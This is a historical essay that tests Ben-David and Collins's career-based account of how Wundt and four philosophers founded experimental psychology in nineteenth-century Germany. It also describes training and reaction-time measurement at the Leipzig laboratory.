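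Titze (1982), in *Enrollment expansion and academic overcrowding*, describes how an oversupply of German graduates recurred in phases, so a person's prospects depended partly on when he was born. Physiologists born around 1835 may have been unlucky in this way. But these phases affected whole professions, including doctors, schoolteachers and university teachers. If the oversupply also reached philosophers, it would have given physiologists no reason to move into philosophy.

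Zloczower's thesis has had critics and followers, and Turner, Kerwin and Woolwine tested it again in *Isis* in 1984. Zloczower studied how careers and discoveries were connected within physiology. A history of physiology can show that its chairs were hard to get, but the claim about Wundt also requires that philosophy chairs were easier to get.

### One market or many?

All these calculations treat Germany as a single job market in which every lecturer could compete for every chair. *State-building and the Origins of Disciplinary Specialization in Nineteenth Century Germany* gives reasons to doubt this. It uses records of full professors' appointments in the life sciences from 1770 to 1880 to test whether university reforms, especially Prussia's, led universities to hire from an open market and professors to specialize. The reforms did neither across Germany as a whole. Until the 1840s they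 encouraged professors to do research and drop traditional subjects, but not to confine themselves to one discipline. Universities outside Prussia, Baden and Bavaria kept promoting their own former students until relatively late in the century.

Where a university promoted its own people, a lecturer from elsewhere had little chance of filling a vacancy. His prospects depended less on the number of rivals in the country than on whether his own professor was likely to leave and whether the faculty preferred someone else. He could be completely blocked even in a field with few candidates nationally. This helps explain the position of Wundt, who failed to get the physiology chair at Heidelberg, his own university, in 1871. It gives less support to Ben-David and Collins's theory, which depends on a condition that affected German physiologists in general, because a career could be blocked locally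 in any discipline at any time.

Heidelberg was also in Baden, one of the three states where outside hiring began earlier. Wundt therefore had more reason than a lecturer in Saxony or Württemberg to fear that candidates from other universities would compete for posts at his own.

### The figures for whole faculties

Ben-David and Collins base their claim that conditions turned against physiology in the 1860s mainly on a different table. It groups scholars by the decade of their habilitation and shows how many became full professors, became extraordinary professors or remained Privatdozenten. The table gives the percentages who remained Privatdozenten, and the percentages who became full professors can be calculated from its numbers.

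| Decade of habilitation | Medical: became full professor | Medical: stayed Privatdozent | Philosophical: became full professor | Philosophical: stayed Privatdozent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–59 | 63% | 16.5% | 64% | 18.1% |
| 1860–69 | 47% | 24.2% | 60% | 19.3% |
| 1870–79 | 43% | 24.0% | 73% | 13.8% |
| 1880–89 | 42% | 30.2% | 66% | 20.1% |
| 1890–99 | 40% | 42.3% | 62% | 25.3% |
| 1900–09 | 38% | 51.8% | 59% | 31.0% |

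Scholars who qualified in the 1850s had almost the same chances of advancement in the medical and philosophical faculties, so Ben-David and Collins exaggerate when they say, in the Russian translation, that chances were much better in medicine. They were right about the later period. Among scholars who qualified in the 1870s, 24.0 per cent of those in medicine never got beyond Privatdozent, compared with 13.8 per cent of those in the philosophical faculty. In medicine 43 per cent became full professors, compared with 73 per cent in the philosophical faculty. These figures would establish the second condition if they were for physiology and philosophy, but they cover whole faculties.

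These figures cover whole faculties, though, so they reveal little about physiology or philosophy in particular. Of the scholars who qualified in the philosophical faculty in the 1870s, 138 became full professors. Germany had only 40 chairs of philosophy in 1873 and 43 in 1880, so most of the 138 must have held chairs in other subjects, from philology to chemistry. Expansion in any of these subjects could explain the faculty's good results in the 1870s.

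The medical column has the same problem. It covers 221 scholars who qualified in the 1870s, a decade that began with few juniors in physiology and ended with six. If 10 of the 221 were physiologists, the overall figure could have been 24.0 per cent whether all ten got chairs or all ten stayed Privatdozenten, because it would have depended mostly on the other 211. The medical faculty also included surgeons, pathologists and eye specialists, many of whom could earn a living from patients. A physician with a good practice might remain a Privatdozent for life without regarding himself as a failure. An experimental physiologist or a philosopher had less to fall back on.

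The table shows that conditions were getting worse in other branches of medicine, so a physiologist willing to switch to one of them would have found the most obvious alternatives crowded too. This supports the idea that he might look outside the medical faculty altogether, but it does not show that he would find room in philosophy.

### How easy was philosophy?

The historian Dorothy Ross criticized Ben-David and Collins's account almost at once, in a 1967 comment in the *American Sociological Review*, and they replied in the same volume. Ash, in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, thinks it "most doubtful" that the interpretation applies to anyone except Wundt. He also recommends a critique by Danziger that gives other reasons for Wundt's change of field.

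Ash's figures on Wundt's assistants suggest that positions in philosophy were not plentiful. Wundt counted seventeen assistants up to 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad. Only three, Külpe, Ernst Dürr and Ernst Meumann, obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities, and the rest apparently did not go into psychology. The thirteen scholars whom Ben-David and Collins list as having habilitated with Wundt did somewhat better. Six found positions elsewhere in Germany, six taught at Leipzig or abroad, and the thirteenth, Hugo Münsterberg, left a post at Freiburg for Harvard.

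Friedrich Schumann, for example, waited nearly twenty years as an assistant, first to Müller at Göttingen and then to Stumpf at Berlin. For much of that time he needed a stipend on top of his salary.

These men came after the founders, and by then many philosophers did not want experimental psychologists in their chairs. Their difficulties do not prove that philosophy was hard to enter in 1874, but they weaken the theory's claim that followers joined the new psychology partly because philosophy had better openings. In 1900 philosophy was less crowded than physiology, with 0.93 juniors per chair against 1.45, but a young experimenter could not count on getting one of its chairs.

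### Did scientists look down on philosophy?

Ben-David and Collins had no counts for the third condition, that philosophy had lower academic standing than physiology, and relied on what people had written. They summarize Paulsen as saying that contempt for speculative philosophy began with the rise of the sciences in the 1830s and faded only towards the end of the century. They name Helmholtz as the leader of the attack on it. In 1845, they report, he and other young scientists in Berlin, including du Bois-Reymond, Ernst Brücke and Carl Ludwig, swore to recognize only the ordinary physical and chemical forces in living bodies. By the 1860s, according to Ben-David and Collins, scientists had almost destroyed philosophy's academic reputation and its claim to stand above the sciences.

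There is strong evidence that physiology was highly respected. Merz credits Müller's school with setting up physiological laboratories all over Germany, modelled on Liebig's at Giessen. Its members filled chairs of medicine, physiology and anatomy throughout the country. Merz also thought people had some justification for calling physiology "a German science". He refers readers to Helmholtz and du Bois-Reymond, who were physiologists praising their own field, but few of their contemporaries would have disagreed.

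The evidence that philosophy had low standing is narrower than it looks. The Berlin oath was about how to explain living things, and it mainly opposed the idea of a special vital force, which physiologists themselves had defended, including Müller. A person could take the oath and still respect a colleague who taught logic or ethics. Merz's remark that physiology "chased away the vague notions of the older metaphysical school" is likewise about speculation in physiology and medicine. Ben-David and Collins cite G. Stanley Hall's 1912 book *Founders of Modern Psychology* as evidence that philosophy's reputation had collapsed by the 1860s. Hall was an experimental psychologist who had studied with Wundt, so he had good reason to remember the old philosophy as discredited.

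Helmholtz despised speculative philosophy but respected the philosophical study of knowledge. In an 1855 lecture at Königsberg in Kant's honour, he argued that the physiology of the senses supported Kant's view that the mind contributes to what people perceive. He wanted philosophers to return to studying knowledge, which he regarded as a proper task that the sciences could not replace.

Some philosophers soon did so. Otto Liebmann called for a return to Kant in 1865, Friedrich Albert Lange published his *History of Materialism* in 1866, and Hermann Cohen's first book on Kant followed in 1871. The neo-Kantians stopped claiming to discover facts about nature by reasoning and asked instead what makes scientific knowledge possible. This gave philosophy a task that did not compete with laboratory research, and scientists had less reason to laugh at it.

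The neo-Kantian revival was nearly ten years old when Wundt went to Zurich. If philosophy had already recovered much of its standing, he was under less pressure to prove that he was still a scientist, and the theory is less able to explain why he brought the laboratory with him. But most of the leading neo-Kantians got their chairs only in the 1870s or later. They also took the success of natural science for granted and saw philosophy's task as interpreting it. This was probably both a sign of philosophy's recovery and an admission that the sciences now set the standard. The second reading fits Ben-David and Collins's theory reasonably well.

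The growth in philosophy chairs before 1880 is weak evidence against the third condition, because the number of chairs did not follow the field's reported reputation. German states increased the number from 36 in 1864 to 43 in 1880, when philosophy's reputation is supposed to have been at its worst. By 1900 the number had slipped to 42, although on Paulsen's account the contempt was beginning to fade, and *State-building* describes student enrolments as exploding in the late nineteenth century. Ministries are more likely to have created chairs because students needed teaching than because they respected philosophy.

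Whether philosophy was less respected than physiology depends on whose opinion counts. Many physiologists of the 1860s surely ranked philosophy below their own subject in its ability to make progress, but ministries, students and the wider public might have ranked the two differently. For a physiologist such as Wundt, the opinion of other physiologists is the relevant one, so the third condition is fairly well supported in his case. The other four founders, all trained as philosophers, also had to care what other philosophers thought, because philosophers would judge their work when a chair fell vacant.

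## Did the founders of experimental psychology come from physiology?

Only Wundt came from physiology. He trained in medicine and taught in a medical faculty for seventeen years before he took a philosophy chair. Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf, Georg Elias Müller and Hermann Ebbinghaus took their doctorates in philosophy and made their careers in it.

| Founder | Doctorate | Habilitation | First chair | Years between | Early book on psychology |
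|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wundt | Medicine, Heidelberg, 1856 | Heidelberg, 1857 | Zurich, 1874 | 17 | *Principles of Physiological Psychology* (1874) |
| Brentano | Philosophy, Tübingen, 1862 | Würzburg, 1866 | Vienna, 1874 | 8 | *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) |
| Stumpf | Philosophy, Göttingen, 1868 | Göttingen, 1870 | Würzburg, 1873 | 3 | *On the Psychological Origin of the Idea of Space* (1873) |
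| Müller | Philosophy, Göttingen, 1873 | Göttingen, 1876 | Czernowitz, 1880 | 4 | *On the Foundations of Psychophysics* (1878) |
| Ebbinghaus | Philosophy, Bonn, 1873 | Berlin, 1880 | Breslau, 1894 | 14 | *On Memory* (1885) |

The philosophers waited between 3 and 14 years for a first chair, and Wundt waited 17. These waits are consistent with the claim that philosophy was easier to enter, but the table doesn't show how many philosophers never got a chair, because everyone in it eventually did. Three of the five founders got their first chair at Zurich, Vienna or Czernowitz, which lay outside the German Empire and are missing from the counts of posts that Ben-David and Collins used.

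### The four philosophers

Brentano was a Catholic priest and an Aristotle scholar. At his habilitation in 1866 he defended the thesis that the true method of philosophy is the method of natural science. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he argued that every mental act is directed at an object, so a person who hopes must hope for something. He used "empirical" to mean based on experience, above all each person's awareness of his own mental acts, and he had no laboratory. He gave up his chair in 1880 to marry, which Austrian law did not allow a former priest to do, and went on teaching in Vienna as a Privatdozent until 1895.

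Stumpf studied with Brentano at Würzburg, and Brentano sent him to Göttingen to take his doctorate with Lotze. He got his first chair at 25. His 1873 book was about how people come to perceive space, and he later became known for experiments on how they hear musical tones.

Müller, who had first studied history and philosophy, also took his doctorate with Lotze. His dissertation was on attention, and his 1878 book criticized Fechner's methods in detail. He succeeded Lotze at Göttingen in 1881 and stayed for forty years.

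Ebbinghaus wrote his dissertation on Eduard von Hartmann's philosophy of the unconscious. He then spent several years in England and France, partly as a private tutor, before he began to measure his own memory. He learned lists of meaningless syllables by heart, waited, and learned them again. If the first learning took time T₁ and the second took T₂, then

savings = (T₁ − T₂) / T₁

A list that took 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 to relearn gives a saving of 34 per cent, which is roughly what Ebbinghaus found after a day. He found a saving of 58 per cent after about 20 minutes and 21 per cent after a month.

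Brentano and Stumpf are difficult to fit into Ben-David and Collins's definitions, which required a psychologist to do empirical work himself. Ben-David and Collins admitted that Brentano was the least experimental of the five founders they listed. If he doesn't meet the requirement, he is not a founder, and if he does, Stumpf had a psychologist for a teacher and should count as a follower. They could reply that Brentano became a psychologist only after he had taught Stumpf, which would allow both men to count as founders.

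### Borrowing from a more respected field

Ben-David and Collins argued that these four saw physiologists taking over questions about the mind and chose to join them rather than accept philosophy's decline. On this view, the four borrowed the methods of a more respected field without having to leave their own.

This is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on different facts. A shortage of physiology chairs gives a physiologist a reason to leave the field, but it doesn't give a philosopher a reason to experiment, because he was never a candidate for those chairs. For the four adopters, the theory requires that philosophy had low standing and that the new methods were available to them. It requires a blocked career in physiology only for Wundt, the one migrant.

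Ben-David and Collins describe philosophers under Wundt's influence as using Fechner's ideas to create the new role, so they might answer that Wundt's move into philosophy gave the other four a role to copy. The dates allow this only for Müller and Ebbinghaus, who qualified later and could have taken Wundt's career as a model. Stumpf had a chair and a book on psychology in 1873, before Wundt held any post in philosophy, and Brentano had been arguing for the methods of natural science since 1866. Brentano cited Wundt in 1874, along with Helmholtz and Fechner, but he could have read Wundt's books whichever faculty Wundt taught in.

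The methods also reached philosophy by other routes. Lotze, who taught both Stumpf and Müller, had qualified in medicine as well as philosophy. He had held his Göttingen chair since 1844, before German universities created most of their physiology chairs, so the crowding of the 1860s cannot explain why he was there. Müller and Ebbinghaus took their idea of mental measurement largely from Fechner, who was a physicist. Ben-David and Collins's evidence about the four is mostly that they had contact with Fechner. This contact shows where they found their methods, but it is weak evidence that they wanted the prestige of physiologists.

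Wundt still had by far the largest school. Thirteen of the 27 followers on the German list had qualified with him. If a blocked career explains his move, it explains how the biggest branch of the new psychology began. The rest of the theory then depends on the attraction of a respected method.

### Wundt as a physiologist

Robinson (1987) describes Wundt's training in detail in *Wilhelm Wundt and the Establishment of Experimental Psychology, 1875-1914*. Wundt was a pastor's son from Baden with no strong wish to be a doctor. According to the chapter *Wundt's first forty three years*, he chose medicine in 1851 partly because it let him leave his mother's house for Tübingen, where her brother Friedrich Arnold was professor of anatomy and physiology. A year later the family decided he was spending too much, and he moved back to Heidelberg, where Arnold had just taken a chair. In 1854 he shared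 a university prize for experiments, done at home with his mother's help, on how cutting certain nerves affects breathing in rabbits. He came first in all three subjects in the state medical examinations of 1855.

He then worked for about half a year in the women's ward of the Heidelberg hospital. One night, after several days with little sleep, he gave a delirious patient iodine from a clearly labelled bottle instead of opium. She spat it out, but for weeks he wondered whether he ought to practise medicine at all. He also tested how accurately patients with paralysis there could tell where they had been touched. By his own account, these tests led him to psychology before he had studied any philosophy seriously.

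Physiology was a sensible choice when Wundt qualified as a lecturer in 1857, because universities were still creating chairs in it. Eduard Pflüger and Rudolf Heidenhain, both about his age, got chairs in 1859, at Bonn and Breslau. Pflüger kept his until 1910, and Heidenhain, who was younger than Wundt, kept his until he died in 1897. Both fit the pattern Zloczower described. However, there were still openings that Wundt was not getting. Isidor Rosenthal, who was four years younger than Wundt, got the physiology chair at Erlangen in 1872.

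In *Wundt before Leipzig* (2001), an essay first published in 1980, Solomon Diamond covered the same years and looked for the reason in Wundt's character. Robinson reports that Diamond started from two painful early memories involving Wundt's father, and inferred that Wundt had a lasting distrust of himself that made him a poor leader for the new science. Diamond also suggested that Wundt had considered becoming an army doctor because he could do little harm to healthy soldiers. Robinson objects that a man afraid of harming patients would have taken a post at a health spa, but Wundt rejected one in favour of a hospital full of seriously ill patients. Two childhood memories, which Wundt wrote down in his eighties, are also very little evidence for explaining the course of his career.

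### The Heidelberg chair in 1871

Helmholtz held the Heidelberg chair of physiology from 1858 until 1871, when he left for a chair of physics in Berlin. The vacancy arose because a physiologist had changed fields, though nobody looked down on physics. Ben-David and Collins, who took the story from Boring's textbook, write that Wundt failed to get the Heidelberg chair and then turned to philosophy.

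Reference works give conflicting accounts of Wundt's position after Helmholtz left. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Wundt, Wilhelm (Maximilian)* lists him as Helmholtz's successor in 1871. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Wilhelm Maximilian (Wilhelm) Wundt* lists him as extraordinary professor from 1864 to 1870 and as "professor" from 1871 to 1873. But the physiology chair went to Wilhelm Kühne, who came from Amsterdam and held it for nearly thirty years. Perhaps Wundt's title or duties changed when Helmholtz left, and later summaries wrongly described this as a succession.

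Both entries also repeat an older mistake, that Wundt was Helmholtz's assistant from 1858 to 1863, as Wundt remembered it. Helmholtz's account implied that Wundt stayed until 1865. Wolfgang Bringmann and two colleagues compared the two accounts in 1976 and preferred Helmholtz's, but left the matter open. Saulo de Freitas Araujo later settled it with archival evidence that the assistantship ran from October 1858 to March 1865, which he reports in *The Logical Mind*, a chapter of his book on Wundt. He takes the case as a warning against relying on Wundt's late recollections. The same caution applies to the claim in the Russian translation of Ben-David and Collins that Wundt remained a Dozent for seventeen years. He went seventeen years without a chair, but he was an extraordinary professor for about ten of them.

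It is harder to say whether the faculty "passed him over". Nobody openly applied for a chair, so one would need to know whether the faculty or the ministry had seriously considered Wundt, and Kühne's appointment does not show this. The story also suggests that Helmholtz's opinion may have counted against Wundt. The encyclopedia entry *Wundt, Wilhelm* describes their relations as "cordial but not close". Ben-David and Collins add, citing Boring, that Helmholtz seems to have seen Wundt's move to philosophy as a betrayal, and that some accounts blame Helmholtz for Wundt's failure to get a post in Berlin in 1894. Even if this is true, it concerns Helmholtz's opinion after the move and cannot explain the decision of 1871.

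Wundt may have failed to get the chair because he was already interested in psychology. According to the Max Planck Institute, he was lecturing on psychology in 1863 and on "physiological psychology" from 1867. A medical faculty that wanted someone to run a physiological institute had an obvious reason to prefer Kühne, a specialist in physiological chemistry. In that case, the career explanation partly reverses cause and effect.

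But Wundt had not given up on physiology. He published a textbook of human physiology in 1865, with new editions in 1868 and 1873, and a handbook of medical physics in 1867. These books show that he had kept himself qualified for a physiology chair, though they don't prove that he wanted one, since textbooks also brought in money.

### A programme twelve years before the chair

Wundt's writings from the early 1860s are the strongest evidence against a purely career-based explanation. Araujo (2016), in *Wundt and the Philosophical Foundations of Psychology*, dates Wundt's first programme for a scientific psychology to 1862, in the introduction to *Contributions to the Theory of Sense Perception*. Wundt argued there that psychology had stagnated because of its methods. He argued that philosophers had forced the facts to fit their metaphysical systems, and that self-observation could not reach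 mental processes outside consciousness. He wanted to add experiments, and statistics for studying life in society. He also wanted to study animals, children and the languages and customs of different peoples to show how the mind develops.

Wundt had already begun to experiment. In September 1861 he reported results on sight and hearing to a congress of naturalists and physicians at Speyer, and in 1862 he described a device he called the thought meter. It was a pendulum clock with a metal bar fixed to the shaft, which rang a bell as the pendulum swung. He reasoned that if a person could take in two things at once, he would see the pendulum's position at the moment he heard the bell. Instead, Wundt found an average gap of an eighth of a second, and concluded that consciousness can hold only one thought at a time. This was a very broad conclusion to draw from one kind of trial, and he did not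 report how many people took part or how he ran the tests.

In 1863 Wundt published 57 lectures on the human and animal mind. The philosopher Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch, a follower of Herbart, accused him in 1864 of knowing psychology only superficially. A more favorable anonymous reviewer called him "the father of experimental psychology" in 1866, eight years before he had a philosophy chair and thirteen before he opened his laboratory.

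Ben-David and Collins write that until Wundt moved to philosophy, he was doing the same work as Helmholtz, Donders and other physiologists who experimented on the senses. That describes some of his research, but his programme also covered language, custom and the social life of animals. They also argue that the move gave him an identity crisis, which only a new method in philosophy could resolve. But he had worked out most of the method twelve years earlier, in a medical faculty, so the crisis cannot have produced it. He was already arguing with philosophers then. Many of the writers he discussed in his work on perception, such as Lotze and Theodor Waitz, were philosophy professors with an interest in psychology.

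After Wundt moved to Leipzig, he wrote a *Logic* (1880–83), an *Ethics* (1886) and a *System of Philosophy* (1889). This does not look like the work of someone who stayed a scientist to keep his distance from philosophers. Araujo regards Wundt's psychology as part of a larger philosophical project. He also criticizes Danziger and Thomas Leahey for relying on these mature works to describe Wundt as opposed to empiricism and induction, because the young Wundt strongly favoured both.

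Careers may still have mattered. Wundt had his programme in 1862, but all the followers that Ben-David and Collins list for him qualified after he had gone to Leipzig. His early writings explain what he wanted to do, but not how he got a post in which he could train others to do it. Araujo, who is writing a philosophical history, does not set out to explain that.

### How the philosophy chairs opened

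The Zurich chair was in "inductive philosophy", meaning philosophy that starts from the results of the sciences. Lange, the historian of materialism, had held it before Wundt, so the university already wanted someone with scientific interests. Ben-David and Collins describe Zurich as a place to wait for a better post in Germany, and Wundt left after a year. The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband succeeded him, according to *Windelband als Heidelberger Ordinarius der Philosophie*, a German account of Windelband's career. Windelband was not an experimenter, so Wundt had not turned the chair into a post for psychologists.

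Leipzig first wanted Kuno Fischer, a celebrated historian of philosophy, who turned the post down. The university then appointed two less famous men with more modest salary demands, Wundt and Max Heinze. Ben-David and Collins attribute Wundt's appointment to the success of *Principles of Physiological Psychology*. The book surely helped, but by this account of the search, the appointment also depended on Fischer's refusal and the university's willingness to divide its money between two people.

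Wundt was not the only conceivable candidate. Millán (2023), in *My Opponent Prof. W*, describes Adolf Horwicz as the main public critic of the choice. Horwicz had published *Psychological Analyses on a Physiological Basis* in 1872, two years before Wundt's book, and it had made a considerable impression. More than one author in the early 1870s therefore had the idea of basing psychology on physiology, but chairs at large universities were much scarcer.

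These appointments are evidence of opportunity, and the writings of the 1860s are evidence of motive. Wundt's move to Zurich is poor evidence for either the intellectual or the career explanation, because he would have gone whether he cared only about psychology or only about getting a chair. A refusal would be better evidence. If he had declined a physiology chair to wait for one in philosophy, the intellectual explanation would be much stronger. The career explanation would be much stronger if he had declined a philosophy chair before 1871 because he hoped to succeed Helmholtz.

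### Wundt as "founder"

Wundt became known as the founding father of psychology in his own lifetime, in large part because of his students. The historian Annette Mülberger explains in her foreword to Araujo's book that many of them took important posts abroad and had an interest in praising the place where they had trained. They often took home an enthusiasm for measurement but only a vague idea of what he thought, which is understandable given that he wrote more than 50,000 pages.

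Boring's *A History of Experimental Psychology* set out the standard account, in which Fechner and Helmholtz were the immediate forerunners and the field began with the Leipzig laboratory in 1879. Boring was a student of Edward Titchener, who had taken his doctorate with Wundt. Around the laboratory's centenary, Arthur Blumenthal and Danziger went back to the German texts and found serious distortions in Boring's account. Later historians presented Wundt as more conservative and more philosophical. He had worked in philosophy all his life, which made it hard to see him as the man who had freed psychology from it.

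Psychology, and even psychological experimentation, was also much older than Boring's story suggests. Christian Wolff had divided the study of the mind into an empirical and a rational part in the first half of the eighteenth century. Johann Gottlob Krüger published an "experimental theory of the mind" in 1756, and Johann Nicolas Tetens described his own experiments in 1777. Araujo finds at least six programmes for psychology in German before Wundt's, several meant to answer Kant's doubts. Wundt preferred to call Weber the father of experimental psychology.

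Horst Gundlach distinguishes two meanings of "psychology" that the founder story conflates. It can mean a field of knowledge, with its own subject matter and methods, or a discipline that universities have to teach as part of training for a profession. The field existed long before Wundt, but he started a continuous school of experimenters at Leipzig, which is close to what Ben-David and Collins meant by founding.

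Criticism of Boring's work still applies to their argument, because they took much of their information about careers from his book, including the story of the Heidelberg chair. Readers can check who studied with whom without accepting Boring's view of Wundt's ideas, but Boring, himself an academic descendant of Wundt, also helped to decide which pupils appear in their family tree.

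## What did the new psychologists do in their philosophy chairs, and how did they train successors?

Wundt trained more of the pupils in that family tree than anyone else. His history of the laboratory, *Institut für experimentelle Psychologie* (1909), dates the start of this work to autumn 1879, when a few students who had been meeting to discuss his lectures began to do experiments in the same room. James McKeen Cattell, an American who had taken his doctorate with Wundt and worked as an assistant in the laboratory, described it in *The Psychological Laboratory at Leipsic* (1888). By then it had four rooms (with two more on the way), a yearly grant for apparatus and a salaried demonstrator, and nineteen students had done original research there in the previous semester.

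The university took some time to recognize the laboratory officially. According to *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, Wundt apparently wrote in a letter that recognition came only after he was offered a chair at Breslau, but elsewhere he implied that his new journal had led to it. The Breslau explanation is plausible, given how much professors gained from such offers.

### A semester at Leipzig

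Beginners took an introductory course, which the assistants took turns teaching. More advanced students met on the first day of the semester, when Wundt announced the research topics. Some topics were new and others continued from earlier semesters, and he tried to take account of what the older members wanted to study. The students then divided into groups with one topic each, usually led by an older member who had already helped with other projects. At the end, each group collected its results and, if they were good enough, prepared them for publication. The records of the experiments belonged to the institute even if nobody published them.

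This is Wundt's own description, which Kusch quotes from a 1910 text. Cattell remembered a looser arrangement, in which Wundt suggested topics but let students choose their direction and encouraged them to find their own problems. Wundt came in every day to answer questions. The rules may have become stricter as the laboratory grew. By 1893 it had 25 members, which Wundt considered the most he could accept.

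A student at Leipzig got a topic, apparatus, partners and a place to publish. Ebbinghaus had none of this when he read Fechner and began to test his own memory. With the Leipzig routine, a student could take up the new role without being unusually determined or inventive.

Wundt supervised 186 dissertations at Leipzig, according to Kusch. Few of these students seem to have become professional psychologists in Germany, since Ben-David and Collins list only thirteen of his pupils. Max Friedrich, who did the laboratory's first study, became a schoolteacher in Bautzen and died young. Other students went home to Russia, Britain or the United States, where several founded laboratories.

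Wundt's journal, *Philosophische Studien* (*Philosophical Studies*), was the first to publish mainly experimental psychology, though it also included papers on logic and the theory of knowledge. Its first complete volume is dated 1883, and it ran until 1903, with a new part coming out whenever Wundt had collected about 150 pages. He chose the title, which he later called a battle cry, to claim that the new psychology was part of philosophy and was neither physiology nor materialism.

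### Timing an act of recognition

Nearly half the research done at Leipzig up to 1888 was about how long mental processes take. Friedrich began this work in the winter of 1879–80. In *Ueber die Apperceptionsdauer bei einfachen und zusammengesetzten Vorstellungen* ("On the duration of apperception in simple and compound ideas"), he wrote that he wanted to know how long it takes to apperceive a compound idea. Wundt compared consciousness to a field of vision with a small area of sharp focus. Apperception was the movement of an idea from the wider field into the focus, roughly what people now call attending to something.

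Wontorra reconstructs the experiment in *Early Apparatus-Based Experimental Psychology, Primarily at Wilhelm Wundt's Leipzig Institute*. The participant looked through a small hole into a dark box and held down a telegraph key. The experimenter closed a switch, which lit the box and at the same moment started a chronoscope, an electric clock that measured thousandths of a second. When the participant let go of the key, the clock stopped.

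Wundt's method required two series of trials. In the first, the person let go as soon as he saw anything. In the second, he let go only after he had recognized what he saw. The difference was supposed to be the duration of the recognition:

recognition time = reaction time after recognizing − simple reaction time

Unlike Donders in task *c*, Wundt asked for the same movement whatever appeared, so he hoped to add the recognition without adding a decision.

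The simple reactions Friedrich measured took about 200 milliseconds. Recognizing which of four colours had appeared added 100 to 300 milliseconds, recognizing a single digit added about 300 milliseconds, and recognizing a six-digit number added about 1.6 seconds. The times varied a great deal between people, and from trial to trial in the same person.

The philosophical question was whether the mind does anything of its own or whether thought is only the interaction of ideas. Wundt thought that Herbart and the associationists had neglected the will, and he regarded attending to something as an activity. If apperception is a separate act, it should add time to a simple reaction, and Friedrich found that it did. But a purely passive process would also take time, and six digits may take longer than one simply because a person has to read more of them. Measuring how long recognition took therefore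 could not show that it was an act of will.

### Why the subtraction can fail

Robert Tigerstedt and Jakob Bergqvist repeated part of the experiment in 1883 and criticized both the apparatus and the calculations. Friedrich replied in *Zur Methodik der Apperceptionsversuche* ("On the method of apperception experiments").

Some faults in the apparatus did little harm. The eye needs time to adjust to a sudden light in a dark box, but this delay affects both series and disappears in the subtraction. The chronoscope was a bigger worry because it could be wrong by more than a tenth of a second if the electric current was too strong or too weak, according to Cattell's *The Time Taken Up by Cerebral Operations* (1886). Friedrich's shortest recognition times for colours were only a tenth of a second. A constant error would also cancel out, but the current could change between series.

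Cattell's more basic objection to Wundt's method was that nobody could check whether the person being tested had recognized the stimulus before moving, because the movement was always the same. When Cattell tried the method on himself, he got no usable results. He either recognized the stimulus and moved at the same time, or made himself wait, which added an act of will.

He went back to Donders's task *c*. The observer, as Cattell called the person taking part, lifted his hand if a white surface appeared and kept still if it did not. There were two observers, B and C, presumably his fellow student Gustav Berger and Cattell himself. Their simple reactions took about 150 milliseconds. The new task took B 61 milliseconds longer and C 95. This extra time had to cover both seeing the light and deciding to move, and Cattell could not separate the two. He simply divided it in half, which gave about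 30 milliseconds for B and 50 for C for each step. He then subtracted the same decision time in his later experiments, with these results:

| What the observer had to recognize | B (milliseconds) | C (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| That a light was present | 30 | 50 |
| One colour out of two | 100 | 110 |
| One colour out of ten | 105 | 117 |
| A picture of a common object | 96 | 117 |
| A capital letter | 119 | 116 |
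| A short English word | 132 | 141 |

The absolute times depend on the guess that the two steps are equally long. Comparisons between most of the rows are safer, because Cattell subtracted the same amount from each. He noticed that a short word took only slightly longer than a single letter, and concluded that people see a word as a whole rather than letter by letter. He thought teachers should take this into account when teaching children to read.

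Even the comparisons need care, because practice shortened the combined time for recognizing and deciding by about 30 milliseconds for B and 20 for C, more than many of the differences in the table. In another experiment, B took 142 milliseconds to tell A from Z, and C took 137. Both were therefore slower with two possible letters than with the whole alphabet, which is hard to believe unless practice or some other change in conditions affected the results.

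Ludwig Lange, another Leipzig researcher, found that a simple reaction took nearly twice as long when people concentrated on the expected signal as when they concentrated on the hand they were about to move. If the two kinds of simple reaction take 230 and 120 milliseconds, and a reaction after recognition takes 300, then recognition takes either 70 or 180 milliseconds, depending on which simple reaction the experimenter subtracts.

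Berger and Cattell also obtained some times for telling stimuli apart that were close to zero, and a few that were negative. A mental act can't take negative time, so something was wrong with the assumption that each step begins only when the previous one has ended. If a person starts to prepare his movement while he is still recognizing the stimulus, the steps overlap and the total time is shorter than their sum. According to Wontorra, the Leipzig researchers gradually gave up the idea of strictly separate steps after these results.

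### Colleagues as observers

Most experiments needed at least two people, an observer and someone to run the apparatus and record the results. At Leipzig both were usually members of the laboratory, and they took turns in the two roles. This helped make the laboratory the community that Danziger described. A student who had been an observer in other people's studies knew what the task felt like before he had to design one. He also needed his colleagues to act as observers in his own experiments, so he had good reason to help with theirs.

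It was an excellent way to train researchers, but the observers often knew what result to expect, as Cattell openly acknowledged in 1888. Glass had studied how accurately people judge short intervals of time, using only himself as the observer. In his last series he tested the intervals at which he expected his judgments to be most and least accurate, and the results matched his expectations. Another researcher, Neiglick, tried to pick the shade of grey halfway between two others. His colleagues disagreed with him at first, then compared their results with his and came to agree. Neiglick thought they had improved with practice, but Cattell thought it more likely that they had moved towards Neiglick's answer.

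Cattell was also suspicious of Julius Merkel, another of Wundt's doctoral students, who reported recognition times of 19 to 26 milliseconds in 120 series of trials with eight people. Cattell thought such close agreement impossible. He warned that experimenters who left out reactions they thought too long or too short might, almost without noticing, leave out the ones that contradicted them. His own rule was to drop the reaction furthest from the average, recalculate the average and repeat, until he had removed three out of thirteen. This at least kept him from choosing which reactions to drop to get the average he wanted.

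### Different versions of the role

The founders' work in their chairs varied. Wundt taught and wrote across philosophy, and 630 students and visitors came to his afternoon lectures in 1912. He thought philosophy should bring together the results of the sciences and examine their methods. He believed experiments could reach only the simpler mental processes, such as sensation and perception, so he proposed studying thought through *Völkerpsychologie*, the comparison of languages, myths and customs across peoples and periods.

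Once Müller and Ebbinghaus had established themselves, they published only on psychology. Neither accepted Wundt's limit on experiments, and many of Ebbinghaus's colleagues thought his work on memory proved Wundt wrong. Müller got facilities for experiments at Göttingen in 1887 and some money for a laboratory from 1891. Contemporaries ranked the laboratory second only to Leipzig's for research.

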